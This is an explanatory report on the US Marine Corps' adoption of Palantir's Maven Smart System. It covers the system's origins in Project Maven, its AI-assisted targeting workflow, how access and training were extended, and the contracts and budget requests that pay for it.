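# The US Marine Corps' adoption of Palantir's Maven Smart System

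## What is the Maven Smart System, and why did the Marine Corps want it?

In August 2025 the United States Marine Corps bought a service-wide license for the Maven Smart System (MSS), software from the American company Palantir that combines military data on a shared map for planning and targeting. The license gave most Marine commands access on the military's network for secret information, and in October 2026 the Corps extended it to the reserves and other networks, as Vincent reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026).

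MSS grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began in 2017 to bring artificial intelligence to military users. People often use the two names interchangeably, but *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), distinguishes them. It defines Maven as the whole program, including its work on software that recognizes targets in imagery, and MSS as the platform on which people see those results, together with data from many other places, and act on them.

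The program's first chief was Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer. According to Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), which draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, Cukor persuaded Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work to concentrate on AI, and Work signed the memo that set up the team. One early problem was that drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded more video than analysts could watch.

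Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018, after employees protested against its work on military AI. Palantir joined soon afterward and is still the main industry partner. According to Probasco, Palantir was at first one of many companies working under another contractor, ECS Federal, and became co-prime contractor as its software turned into the program's main user interface.

MSS took shape in the Army. Cukor wanted AI to connect intelligence staffs, who find things, with operations staffs, who act on those findings, and the 18th Airborne Corps was willing to try. In an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon, its soldiers practiced the whole targeting process, from simulations to live fire at practice targets, while engineers worked beside them and revised the software in 90-day cycles. The first partner from another service was II Marine Expeditionary Force (MEF), one of three MEFs,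 the largest Marine combat formations. Marines therefore knew the system years before their service bought it.

The Pentagon now ties MSS to an aim called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. Command and control is how commanders learn what is happening, decide, and direct their forces. CJADC2 means doing this across services and allies by linking their sensors, weapons and data through one network, as DefenseScoop explains in *Marine Corps releases new guidance on Maven Smart System rollout* (2025). It is a capability rather than a product, and MSS is one component of it. CSIS cites an April 2025 finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide CJADC2 and no concrete goals for tracking its progress. So an official who says MSS advances CJADC2 is describing the direction of the work, because there is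 no agreed standard that MSS could have met.

From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles satellite imagery and mapping, produced the system's vision models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) paid for the MSS licenses. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that all oversight of MSS move to the CDAO. By that September every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region or a function) was using MSS, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), and the Pentagon was adding supply, readiness and budget data to a system that had begun as a link between intelligence and operations.

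### How a detection becomes a strike

Before MSS, an analyst might have to consult several unconnected systems and sometimes carry printouts between them. Cukor has said that people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. These figures are a founder's estimate rather than measurements, but they describe the problem the software addresses.

For example, a Marine unit on a Pacific island might be watching a strait full of fishing boats, ferries and cargo ships, with an enemy missile boat somewhere among them.

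The software first merges the feeds. The unit's coastal radar shows forty vessels, and thirty-eight of them are sending civilian transponder signals. An hour-old satellite image, radar data from a Navy patrol aircraft and live drone video each cover part of the same water. On the combined map, a Marine can see that two vessels are moving without a transponder signal. Real deployments are much larger. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites.

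Computer-vision models, programs trained to recognize kinds of objects in images, then scan the drone video and draw a yellow box around each of the two silent vessels. A box means that the vessel looks like one of those kinds of objects, here a small warship. It does not show whose vessel it is or whether anyone may attack it.

An analyst therefore checks the boxes. One vessel is a trawler with a crane on its stern, so the analyst rejects the label. The other is the missile boat. The people doing this check need to know when to distrust the model. Probasco reports that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed, and that operators sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy fell.

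The confirmed boat now enters a queue of targets awaiting approval. Staff attach the image and the radar track, see that a ferry on the no-strike list is two miles away, and send the file to the officer with authority over it. Meanwhile, the software ranks the available weapons by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. A shore-based missile battery could hit the boat in eight minutes, while a pair of fighters would need twenty-five and would have to refuel. The ranking depends on accurate data. If the battery fired its last missile this morning and nobody recorded it, the software would still rank it first.

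The officer picks the battery and orders the strike from the same screen. Afterward the drone's video shows the boat burning but afloat, an analyst records the damage, and the officer decides whether to strike again.

How much of this a person must do depends partly on the software's settings. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports what Palantir representatives told the defense publication Janes in May 2026. They said that once an operator has approved a target, the company's platform can pass the data directly to the weapon. In one example, the software sent a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot had only to confirm by releasing the missile. Palantir's UK defense lead said that a human stays in the loop but that each military chooses, within the law, how far to automate. These remarks concern the software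 underlying MSS and its customers generally, so they do not show how the Marine Corps has configured its version.

### The components and the models

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* (2025) lists five components: Foundry, Gaia, Target Workbench, Maverick and LogX. It does not explain them individually. Palantir's public documents give some detail, but they describe general products, and the military versions may differ.

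Foundry organizes the data. Palantir's *Application reference* lists tools that apply rules to datasets, place data from across the platform on a map, and schedule scarce resources. Gaia is a map on which people work. According to Palantir's *Create Ontology objects from Gaia*, a user can draw a shape on the map and tag it as an object of a certain type, so a circle around a harbor also becomes a record in the database. Palantir's *Add Ontology data to Gaia* explains that objects held in Foundry can also appear in Gaia.

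Target Workbench is the queue from the invented example. The brochure *Target Workbench* (Palantir, 2023) shows a board with a column for each stage of targeting, from identification to damage assessment. Each target has a card that staff move from column to column. An organization can name the stages to match its own procedure and set which approvals a sensitive target needs. The board records changes to each target and warns when intelligence is getting old. Permissions limit what each person sees, so an imagery analyst might see only the columns for targets under investigation and targets sent for approval. Target Workbench can also connect to separate tools that match weapons to targets. The brochure is the seller's own description, so it is evidence of the features but not of how well they work.

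The functions of Maverick and LogX are less clear. Neither the Corps nor Palantir appears to have published a usable description of Maverick. The name LogX suggests logistics, and *LogX*, from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, describes an agency program of the same name to track supplies in real time. No public document connects that program to the MSS component, and the shared name may be a coincidence.

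The October 2026 message that Vincent quotes calls MSS a government-owned, contractor-operated commercial platform. Yet the Corps pays for a license, as customers do when someone else owns the code. The message also specifies that the Defense Department owns the data and interfaces, and "government-owned" may refer to those.

MSS uses two kinds of AI. The vision models described above analyze images, and engineers often train them for one narrow job, such as finding vehicles. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were added later and work mainly on text. MSS users can ask them questions in ordinary English, use them to work through uploaded documents, or request possible courses of action. A former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA told Manson that the language models can also take in thousands of detections from the vision models and find patterns over time.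 An analyst can catch a mislabeled boat by checking the image on the screen, but an error in a summary of a thousand detections is much harder to catch. The language models in MSS have come from the AI company Anthropic, which makes Claude. Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that the Marine Corps will not use Claude.

### What a forward force gets from a shared map

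The Corps' reasons have a lot to do with where it expects to fight. It wants its units to be able to serve as a "stand-in force", which operates within range of an enemy's weapons from the start instead of trying to break in later. Such a unit, on an island or a coast, is close enough to see a good deal but usually too small to do much about it alone. Its surface radar reaches roughly to the horizon and can give away its position whenever it is on. A satellite or aircraft that belongs to someone else will be the first to detect ships farther out. When the Marines do find a ship, the missile best placed to hit it may belong to the Navy or the Air Force.

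That makes it valuable for the services to share tracking of what is at sea, which the military calls maritime domain awareness, and to conduct joint fires, in which one service fires its weapons using another's information. The U.S. Marine Corps message includes both in its primary objective for MSS, along with awareness of supplies. General Eric Smith, the Commandant of the Marine Corps, also gave maritime domain awareness and joint fires as reasons in *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (U.S. Marine Corps, 2025), the press release on the purchase. The message adds that each MEF must be able to serve as headquarters for a joint task force, which commands units from several services. Doing so is easier with software those services already use.

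The reasoning seems sound, but it depends on the unit staying connected and on the data being there to share. The 2025 license gave access through a secret-level cloud, and an enemy close enough to shoot at a unit can also try to jam its links. The message does not explain how Marines would use MSS after losing the connection. In August 2026, the service was still discussing use at the tactical edge at a summit on MSS.

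Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown University center that published Probasco's study, looked at two military processes that similar software might improve: ammunition resupply and the planning of daily air sorties. In both, getting the data was a bigger obstacle than writing the software, because individual units kept much of it in slides and homemade spreadsheets that no central system could read.

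### How the Corps came to choose it

I MEF, in California, made the formal request in the autumn of 2024 by submitting an urgent universal need statement, which field commands use to ask for equipment they say they cannot wait for. Its title refers to an AI-enabled battle management platform for the entire Marine Corps and does not name a product. In March 2025 the Deputy Commandant for Combat Development and Integration, the general in charge of deciding what the Corps needs, approved the idea.

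According to the message, the Corps settled on MSS mainly because it had "emerged as the standard fires and effects integration platform" across several combatant commands. The message names the Indo-Pacific, Central and European Commands. All three were among the five commands that received access under a May 2024 contract, as Albon reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024). Indo-Pacific Command, under which Marines would fight in the Pacific, was therefore already adopting the system. A further contract that September extended access to all the services, including the Marines, according to GovConWire's *Palantir Receives $100M Army Contract for Maven Smart System Expansion* (2024). Many newer companies also build their tools to work with MSS from the start, the director of Project Dynamis, the Corps' effort to modernize command and control, said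 in remarks that AFCEA, a military communications association, published.

This is a good argument for compatibility but much weaker evidence that MSS was the best product available. The message does not mention any rival products or comparisons.

The Corps had not finished its own trials either when it signed the contract on August 15, 2025. A limited number of users in each of the three MEFs were taking part in an extended field user evaluation, which, according to the message, was expected to end by the close of the fiscal year on September 30. Interim results may have been enough to justify the decision, but the message gives no scores, error rates or user ratings. It says only that the evaluations and related experiments had informed best practices and produced valuable feedback on workflow and data integration.

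The press release makes the stronger claim that the Corps contracted for MSS "within five months of receiving a request from the FMF". The FMF, or Fleet Marine Force, is the operating part of the service and includes I MEF. The dates do not support this claim. The license message gives the date of the need statement only as 110924, which is November 9, 2024 in the usual American order, nine months before the contract, or September 11 if the day comes first, eleven months before. The approval document is dated 040325, either April 3 or March 4, 2025. The message places the approval in March, so the day-first reading fits somewhat better, which suggests the gap was eleven months.

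Five months roughly matches the time from approval to contract, which was a little over five months counting from March 4 and a little over four from April 3. Whoever wrote the release most likely counted from approval. But by the time headquarters approved the system, the Marines who asked for it had been waiting for months.

Nine or eleven months may still be quick for the Pentagon. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said in September 2026 that going from a broad call for proposals to permission to run software on department networks "could be 18 months", according to Defense One. The comparison slightly favors the Corps, because MSS was already running on the secret network when the Marines came to buy it.

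## Who in the Marine Corps can use it, and how has access spread?

In a press release on September 10, 2025, the U.S. Marine Corps announced that the new contract gave "all Marines" access to MSS, from tactical units to support organizations at home. MARADMIN 424/25, an administrative message sent to the whole service that week, limited access to Marines who were serving in or with one of the listed commands and had an account on SIPRNet, the military's secret-level network.

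The U.S. Marine Corps message lists who is eligible for access, and the list covers most of the service. It includes the departments of Marine headquarters, the three Marine expeditionary forces with their divisions, aircraft wings and logistics groups, the special operations command, and Marine-led task forces. It also includes training schools, the logistics and acquisition commands, the service's experimental laboratory, and bases and air stations. An unlisted unit qualifies if its parent command is listed, and so do Marines in joint assignments outside the Corps. There is no cap on the number of accounts.

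The SIPRNet requirement probably excluded more people than the list did. Access to the network requires a security clearance and a job that involves classified information, which a cook or a truck mechanic may not have. Neither document says how many Marines have SIPRNet accounts, so it is unclear how many could have signed up in 2025.

Marine Forces Reserve, which commands the Corps' part-time units, had to wait for a later version of the rules, which the Corps promised would address it. In the meantime, reservists called up to support a unit with MSS could get access through that unit. The license also did not fully cover most of the headquarters that represent the Corps at the combatant commands, because those commands generally provide the accounts themselves. Marines on these staffs could therefore be using MSS outside the Corps' license.

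The Corps' first priority was getting Maven to the MEFs for maritime awareness, joint fires and supply tracking. A secondary objective was to give headquarters and support commands better data management and AI tools for designing, preparing and sustaining forces. The press release describes a more modest role for the support commands: training, testing connections with other systems, and helping deployed units from home.

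### How a unit takes up the system

Under the 2025 rules, a Marine on SIPRNet registered with an identity service run by the NGA and then requested an MSS account, which someone reviewed by hand. Anyone in a MEF who was refused, or got no answer within two business days, went to a field service representative, a technical specialist who supports the unit on site. The message does not name these specialists' employer, but it is probably Palantir.

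New users could train by watching short videos and reading briefings on SIPRNet. Once they had an account, they could also open a training hub inside MSS. A MEF could arrange sessions with its field representatives, send people to the NGA's headquarters in Virginia, or ask the NGA or Palantir for a traveling team of instructors.

After that, the unit has to change how it works. Suppose a logistics battalion tracks its fuel in a spreadsheet and emails the total to its superiors every evening. Even once everyone has an account, someone has to connect the fuel figures to MSS and keep them current, and the superiors have to check the shared screen instead of waiting for the email. The Corps expected each command to adjust its data connections, displays and tactics several times as it learned. It pointed units to lessons that other Marines and the Army had recorded, and to a chat channel for MSS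 users on SIPRNet.

### Project Dynamis and Task Force Maven

Project Dynamis leads the Corps' integration of MSS, an official said in April 2026 (Vincent, 2026). The project's team helped arrange the MSS contract before the Corps formally established the project, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Announces Project Dynamis to Accelerate AI-Powered Decision Advantage*. Its director, Colonel Arlon Smith, is also the first contact listed in MARADMIN 424/25.

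A cross-functional team with members from across the Corps sets common rules for the Maven Smart System (MSS), decides which training requests come first, and connects MSS with the Corps' other command systems. Each command still decides how to fit the software into its work.

Since December 2025, Project Dynamis has also run exercises in which software engineers rewrite code while Marines are using it. For the fifth, in March 2026, Marines from I MEF joined an Army division at Fort Carson, Colorado. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time* (2026), an Army special forces group passed target data from a commercial network through the division's systems to a Marine weapon. MSS supplied the common picture of the battlefield. The team also worked on ways for smaller units with poor communications to use MSS data.

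Vincent reports that Task Force Maven leads the work on MSS with Project Dynamis, and in October 2026 the Corps asked commands headed by generals to tell the two teams who was in charge of MSS locally. The Corps does not appear to have published the task force's size, its commander's name, or how it divides the work with Project Dynamis.

### Required reports and standard platforms

In 2025 the Corps encouraged units to adopt MSS but did not order them to. That policy changed in the summer of 2026 because of paperwork.

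Marine units send situation reports, or SITREPs, up the chain of command to describe their operations. Staff at each level used to write these as narratives and merge the ones they received from below. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN)* (2026) required all units to switch on July 7 to ODIN, an application inside MSS. Marines enter separate data points in ODIN instead of paragraphs, and the software gathers them on a dashboard for commanders, according to C4ISRNET's *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*. DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps mandates use of new digital app for SITREPs* (2026) reported that the Corps also expected ODIN to fill in data automatically from existing databases. Both articles were published before the launch and describe the plan.

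To comply, commanders had to activate their own MSS licenses and choose key staff to do the same. Even commanders with no interest in targeting software now needed an account to file a routine report. The report's required contents stayed the same, because the existing order on SITREPs remains in force until the Corps finishes rewriting it. C4ISRNET reported that ODIN would also replace the manual process for after-action reports, but under the U.S. Marine Corps message, units still send those to Training and Education Command.

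The order applied to the Marine Corps "Total Force", a term that includes the reserves, so it seems to have covered reserve units twelve weeks before their own license began on October 1. Headquarters planned separate instructions for ODIN, which may have told reserve units how to report during those weeks. By October the new application had replaced the manual process, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). The Corps does not appear to have published how many units are filing through it.

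Two weeks after the switch, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Software Information Resource Manual* (2026) named MSS as one of six standard platforms for AI, data and software work. The others include GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's service for chatbots and similar tools, and the Tactical Assault Kit, a mapping application. The Corps wants to stop units from buying their own versions of things it already has. A unit that needs something else must first go to the manager responsible for that kind of software.

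The message also makes it easier to build on MSS than outside it. A tool that stays within the platform's existing security approval needs no further cybersecurity review, but one that uses personal or health information still needs a privacy assessment and specific approval. The Corps checks quarterly whether units' tools on these platforms follow its rules for managing software. Units don't have to choose MSS over the other five platforms, but they now have a reason to try new ideas there first.

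The Corps' 2026 plan for installations and logistics also lists MSS, alongside two dedicated logistics systems, according to Seapower's *Marine Corps Releases 2026 Installations and Logistics Enterprise Plan*. This fits the original aim of tracking supplies, but being listed does not show that supply units have connected their data.

### The October 2026 license

The next license took effect on October 1, 2026, and the Corps announced it later that month. It kept the 2025 list of commands, added Marine Forces Reserve, and removed the restriction to SIPRNet. Marines in the covered commands can now get MSS accounts "within those domains they have authorized access", according to the message Vincent quotes. An anonymous source familiar with the work told Vincent that this means unclassified, secret and top secret versions. The headquarters that represent the Corps at combatant commands still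 get their accounts from those commands.

The unclassified version may add the most users, because a Marine who has no SIPRNet account may well have an ordinary one. That Marine will not see everything a SIPRNet user in the same unit sees, since secret information cannot appear on an unclassified network. For example, a supply clerk might be able to check spare parts on MSS without seeing a ship's track or a target.

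The instructions are also firmer than they were a year earlier. Commands at every level are to provide accounts to authorized personnel, choose someone to lead the work on MSS, and find that person's counterparts in the units above and below their own. The Corps did not immediately answer Vincent's questions about what had prompted the message or what the license cost.

The message refers to an "updated MSS Implementation Plan" that the Corps will publish separately. The Corps had promised an implementation plan in September 2025, and the word "updated" suggests that Project Dynamis wrote one. Neither version appears to be public, though either could be available to Marines on a restricted network. Without the plan, outsiders cannot tell which units the Corps expects to use MSS, for what, and by when.

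### How many Marines use it

About 5,500 Marines used MSS in the month before a Marine Corps summit on the system in late August 2026, according to a Corps statement that Terrill cites. That was about 3 percent of the roughly 170,000 active-duty Marines, a year after the Corps bought the first license.

Most Marines do not plan operations or choose targets, and a unit can benefit from MSS even if only a few of its staff use it, so a small share is not necessarily a bad result. But the figure does not show how often the 5,500 people used MSS or what for. The month it covers also fell just after ODIN became compulsory, so some of them may have logged in only to file a report. The Corps presented the number as evidence of growing demand, which is plausible given the ODIN order, but Terrill cites no earlier figure for comparison.

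A Pentagon official said the whole Defense Department had more than 100,000 MSS users by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Marines are about one in eight of the country's active-duty troops but, taking the Marine and department figures at face value, only roughly one in twenty MSS users, which would put the Corps behind the department as a whole. The comparison is unreliable, however, because the Marine figure covers a single month, while the department figure may include everyone with an account and may include civilians. The Marine figure may also leave out Marines who get their accounts through a combatant command.

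No newer Marine figure appears to be public, so it is too early to tell what difference the October license has made.

### Training

In September 2025 the Corps told units to "anticipate a heavy demand for training support" and put Project Dynamis in charge of prioritizing requests, though setting priorities does not add instructors.

II MEF, on the East Coast, began running its own monthly workshops on AI and on using systems such as MSS in daily work. About 170 Marines, from lance corporals to generals, had attended by mid-December 2025, according to *II MEF Advanced AI Command Course* (Lindsey, 2025). That is a small number for a force of tens of thousands, and not all of the teaching concerned MSS. The December session, for example, taught senior commanders to write good prompts for language models.

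By September 2026 the Corps had its own MSS training hub on SIPRNet, according to *SI and Data Management Training*, a Semper Admin Portal web page that summarizes the Corps' training catalog. The hub lists local representatives who can help arrange training for a command. Its location could become a problem under the October license, because a Marine with only an unclassified account cannot open a SIPRNet site. Terrill reports that the Corps has also put training materials on Intelink, a government information-sharing service, but it is unclear whether these include lessons for unclassified users.

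Every Marine must also finish a basic AI course by the end of 2026. The course takes about 45 minutes and introduces general concepts and GenAI.mil, according to DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps mandates basic AI training course for all troops* (2026). It is not training in MSS, and a Marine could complete it without learning how to check a detection or file a report in ODIN.

In March 2026 the Army directed its staff college for mid-career officers to make Maven part of the core curriculum, C4ISRNET reports. The Marine Corps' publicly described measures depend more on online material and on help within each command. The local leads it asked for in October could reduce Project Dynamis's workload if commands give them enough time for the job. The Corps does not appear to have published how many Marines it has trained on MSS, how many field representatives it has, or how long units wait for instruction,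 so the size of the shortage is unknown.

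## Which contracts pay for it, and what does it cost?

The Marine Corps has not published the price of its MSS license. It finalized the contract with Palantir on August 15, 2025, in partnership with the CDAO, the Army Research Laboratory and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that helps the military buy commercial technology. Neither the Marine Corps press release nor the licensing message gives a value or a contract number. The Corps also gave no price when the license grew in October 2026. Secrecy may be one reason, since much about Palantir's military pricing is reportedly classified, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (2026).

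The only public dollar figure for MSS in the Marine Corps appears to be $12.2 million. It comes from the service's unfunded priorities list for fiscal 2026 (Marine Corps, 2025), which shows what the service would buy if Congress gave it more than the president's budget requested. MSS ranked fourth of 37 items, ahead of body armor and helmets, and made up less than half a percent of the list's $2.8 billion total.

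The $12.2 million is what the Corps wanted but lacked for one year, not the contract price. The Corps may have had other money for MSS, either in its regular budget or from the CDAO. Fiscal 2026 began nearly seven weeks after the contract, so the $12.2 million would have helped continue the license, not start it. The list does not show whether Congress provided the money.

The Navy Department's budget, which covers the Marine Corps, does not appear to have a separate line for MSS licenses. The Corps requested $15.0 million for 2026 under "Unmanned Air Systems (Intel)", but HigherGov's *Unmanned Air Systems (Intel)* places that money in a broader program for processing intelligence.

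### Three contracts that are easy to confuse

The military has bought MSS through three contracts run by the Army. All are indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contracts, which set the terms and a ceiling, the most that agencies may order over the contract's life. The government commits money, called an obligation, only when an office places an order. If a command orders $5 million of licenses under a contract with a $500 million ceiling, the obligation is $5 million.

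The largest contract devoted to MSS dates from May 2024, and the CDAO funds it. According to HigherGov's *W911QX24D0012*, a web page that republishes federal contract records, the contract followed successful prototypes and began with a ceiling of $480 million. In May 2025 the Army added $795 million for software licenses, which brought the ceiling to $1.275 billion. News reports about MSS, including Vincent's on the Marine license, often cite that ceiling, which readers could mistake for the amount spent or the price of the Marine license.

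By September 2025 the government had obligated about $292.7 million under this CDAO contract, or 23 percent of the ceiling. HigherGov's summary puts obligations at $328.9 million, but the same page elsewhere lists that sum as the value of the awards. Voidly's *PALANTIR USG INC* (2026), a copy of a federal spending record, supports the lower figure. Four months after the Army raised the ceiling, obligations were still below the original $480 million. The increase made room for orders that officials expected, some of which may never be placed.

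The smaller September 2024 contract opened MSS to all five military services, including the Marines. It is worth up to $99.8 million over five years and covers user licenses with some supporting software and hardware, according to the official announcement in Defense Daily. Federal Compass' undated summary, *W911QX24D0026*, shows $20 million in obligations. A single order for MSS licenses had reached $70.7 million by September 2025, according to a spending record on Voidly. Neither record breaks its figure down by service.

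The third contract covers Palantir's commercial products in general. The U.S. Army (2025) signed it on July 31, 2025, two weeks before the Marine contract, to combine 75 existing contracts into one. The Army and other Defense Department agencies can buy up to $10 billion in total through it over ten years, though the Army stressed that this was a maximum and not a commitment. Three weeks after the signing, obligations were $13.8 million, according to HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039*.

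Some offices have since bought MSS through the Army agreement. In January 2026 Army Sustainment Command placed a one-year order worth up to $3.2 million, as HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039-W519TC26F0043* shows. In March the Army ordered $188,093 of on-site support for MSS users in its Fifth Corps, according to Govly's *Palantir USG Delivery Order for MSS Field Service Support at Fort Knox*.

| Contract | Official number | Orders allowed until | Ceiling | Obligated by August or September 2025 |
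|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO contract for MSS | W911QX-24-D-0012 | May 2029 | $1.275 billion | $292.7 million |
| Services contract for MSS | W911QX-24-D-0026 | September 2029 | $99.8 million | $70.7 million |
| Army agreement for all Palantir products | W519TC-25-D-0039 | July 2035 | $10 billion | $13.8 million |

### Which contract covers the Marines?

No public record appears to show an MSS order for the Marine Corps from around August 15, 2025, under any of the three.

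The Army Research Laboratory's part in the purchase is the best clue to which contract pays for it. Palantir announced in 2024 that the laboratory had awarded the services contract. That contract also lists the Marines as users and had about $29 million left under its ceiling in September 2025, so it seems the most likely source. The CDAO contract is also possible. It came from an Army contracting office with the same code, the CDAO was a partner in the Marine purchase, and the Army had just made room under the contract for more licenses. The Army agreement was open to the Marines too, but a different office, in Illinois, manages it, and nothing public connects it to the laboratory.

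The $70.7 million record is dated September 15, 2025, a month after the Marine contract, but that date is weak evidence of when the Marines or anyone else bought licenses. The record for the CDAO contract has the same date and a time 72 minutes later, so someone was probably updating the database that afternoon.

Two orders under the Army agreement could also be mistaken for the Marine purchase. The first, from August 2025, is worth up to $10.0 million, but HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039-W519TC25F0331* labels it as a task order for Forscom, the Army's Forces Command. The second, from January 2026, is for one year of Palantir licenses and is worth up to $64.6 million. HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039-N0018926FZ079* lists it under a number in the Navy's format. Some of those licenses could be for Marines, since the Marine Corps is part of the Navy Department, but the published description mentions neither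 Marines nor MSS.

### The Feinberg memo

In a memo dated March 9, 2026, Deputy Secretary Feinberg moved oversight of MSS to the CDAO and ordered the Pentagon to make the system a program of record by the end of September. A program of record has its own funding line in the defense budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*. Feinberg wrote that MSS needed "stable funding and resourcing" for its development and its integration across the military.

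The change could also affect training. Probasco told DefenseScoop that the services do not really start organizing training and maintenance for a system until they see that it is a program of record. She thought this partly explained why MSS had no formal training. She also said MSS had grown quickly because it had so little structure, and warned that the new status might stifle the innovation that made it popular.

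The label had already caused some confusion, as the US Marine Corps called MSS a "Joint Program of Record" in a September 2025 message, six months before Feinberg's memo. The distinction between Maven and MSS probably explains this. Palantir's 2024 announcement says Project Maven moved to the NGA in 2023 and became a program of record there under the name Maven. Feinberg's memo concerned MSS itself.

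Under the memo, officials also had to transfer all MSS contracts to the Army agreement, which would handle future purchases, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*. The CDAO may not keep MSS permanently, because Feinberg asked for a study of whether a new CJADC2 office should take it over.

It is unclear whether all this happened on time. The memo set almost two dozen tasks, and the undersecretary for research and engineering could change the dates if a task threatened to disrupt the delivery of MSS to troops. In May the CDAO's chief told Congress that the transition was under way (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). On September 22, eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the transition as an instruction with a due date. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced its completion since.

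The current Marine license took effect on October 1, the day after the deadline. If the transfer went to plan, it should be an order under the Army agreement, whatever contract the Corps used in 2025. The older orders' end dates would also have suited a move. The large services order was due to end on March 31, 2026, and the main order under the CDAO contract on May 31. But no public order confirms that the Marine license moved to the Army agreement.

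### The 2027 budget request

For fiscal 2027, which began the same day as the new Marine license, the Pentagon asked Congress for more than $2 billion for a program called Mission Command Applications. Over $1.5 billion of that would expand access to MSS, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). The rest includes $60 million for a browser-based command center for users with poor connections, which are common in the forward units the Marines want to equip.

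The program had planned to spend about $103 million in 2025 and $240 million in 2026, so the request is more than eight times the previous year's amount. Budget officials attributed the increase to the program's change from a "rapidly deployed product" to a program of record. They also planned to request over $1.9 billion a year from 2028 through 2031.

The published descriptions give no Marine share, so it is unclear how much of this would reach the Marines. DefenseScoop says the request would pay for technology for the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the National Guard Bureau, but the budget documents it quotes also refer to licenses for the "Joint Force and Services", and the Marine Corps is a service. Marines who get their accounts through a combatant command could benefit either way. If the CDAO also paid for the service-wide license, the Corps would need little or no MSS money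 in its own budget, which might explain why no such line is visible.

Other publications give totals that are hard to reconcile. *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists $2.3 billion in the 2027 request for MSS and the Joint Fires Network, which connects battlefield intelligence to weapons. ISS Tracker's *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system* gives the same amount for both systems but spreads it over five years.

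The $2.3 billion is more likely to cover one year than five. The yearly figures in DefenseScoop's report total more than $9.6 billion for 2027 through 2031, so $2.3 billion could not cover five years of the same work. DefenseScoop reports roughly $2 billion for 2027, and the Joint Fires Network may account for the difference, though none of these publications confirms this. ISS Tracker also describes nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 as earlier funding for Maven, but that is the ceiling of the CDAO contract. The budget figures for 2027 through 2031 are requests and plans, and Congress decides how much to provide.

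### Buying from one company

The Army awarded both the CDAO contract and the Army agreement without competition, and each drew one bid. HigherGov lists the CDAO contract as a follow-on to earlier work. The stated reason for not competing the Army agreement is that only one company can provide the product.

HigherGov's *Tradewinds Maven Smart System (MSS)* (2024) indicates that the Army awarded the services contract through Tradewinds, a Pentagon marketplace where companies present their products in five-minute videos. Stanley told an audience in September 2026 that Tradewinds "satisfies the competitive requirement", according to Defense One. Federal Compass lists 999 offers for the contract, but that number is probably a placeholder. None of these sources shows which rival products, if any, the Army considered.

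About half of the $3.2 billion that federal agencies have obligated to Palantir since 2024 came through no-bid contracts, according to Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (2026). In the first half of 2026, such contracts made up 14.8 percent of all federal awards. Palantir seems to rely on them more than most contractors do, though the comparison is rough because it is unclear from the article whether the 14.8 percent is a share of contracts or of dollars.

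Criticism grew in August 2026, when reporters obtained a one-page memo from Feinberg titled "Funding Palantir". In it, he told Pentagon officials to provide up to $243.9 million for the company's services through March 2027 and to look for ways to pay for more through 2028. Defense One objected that Feinberg mentioned none of the reasons that allow agencies to skip competition, such as urgency or the lack of another supplier. That omission is weaker evidence than it sounds, because agencies must document those reasons when they award a contract, and the memo is an instruction to find money. Still, the Pentagon would not tell DefenseScoop what it was buying or which accounts would pay. An official called such memos standard practice across many companies but declined to give other examples.

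The memo should not count toward the cost of MSS because it does not mention the system. It describes work on delays in producing and maintaining munitions and the vehicles that deliver them.

The Pentagon's first defense of its approach is speed. In his statement to Congress, Stanley said that older programs of record often delivered technology that was already obsolete when it arrived, and that his office could now award some flexible agreements in as little as 45 days. He has also argued for licensing software instead of owning it, because the company then handles development and the military can keep asking for changes during the license period. But the Pentagon can buy quickly without limiting itself to a single bidder. Stanley's own example of fast buying was Tradewinds, which he said meets the rule on competition.

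The Army argues that its agreement lowers prices because it sets volume discounts and removes the fees that resellers and other contractors used to add. A large buyer can reasonably expect a better price than 75 separate contracts would bring, but the Army has not published prices from before and after the agreement, so outsiders cannot calculate the savings.

For the Marines, the best argument for MSS is still compatibility with the other services. Stanley says MSS has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems across the military. But leaving a shared system gets harder for any one unit as more units use it.

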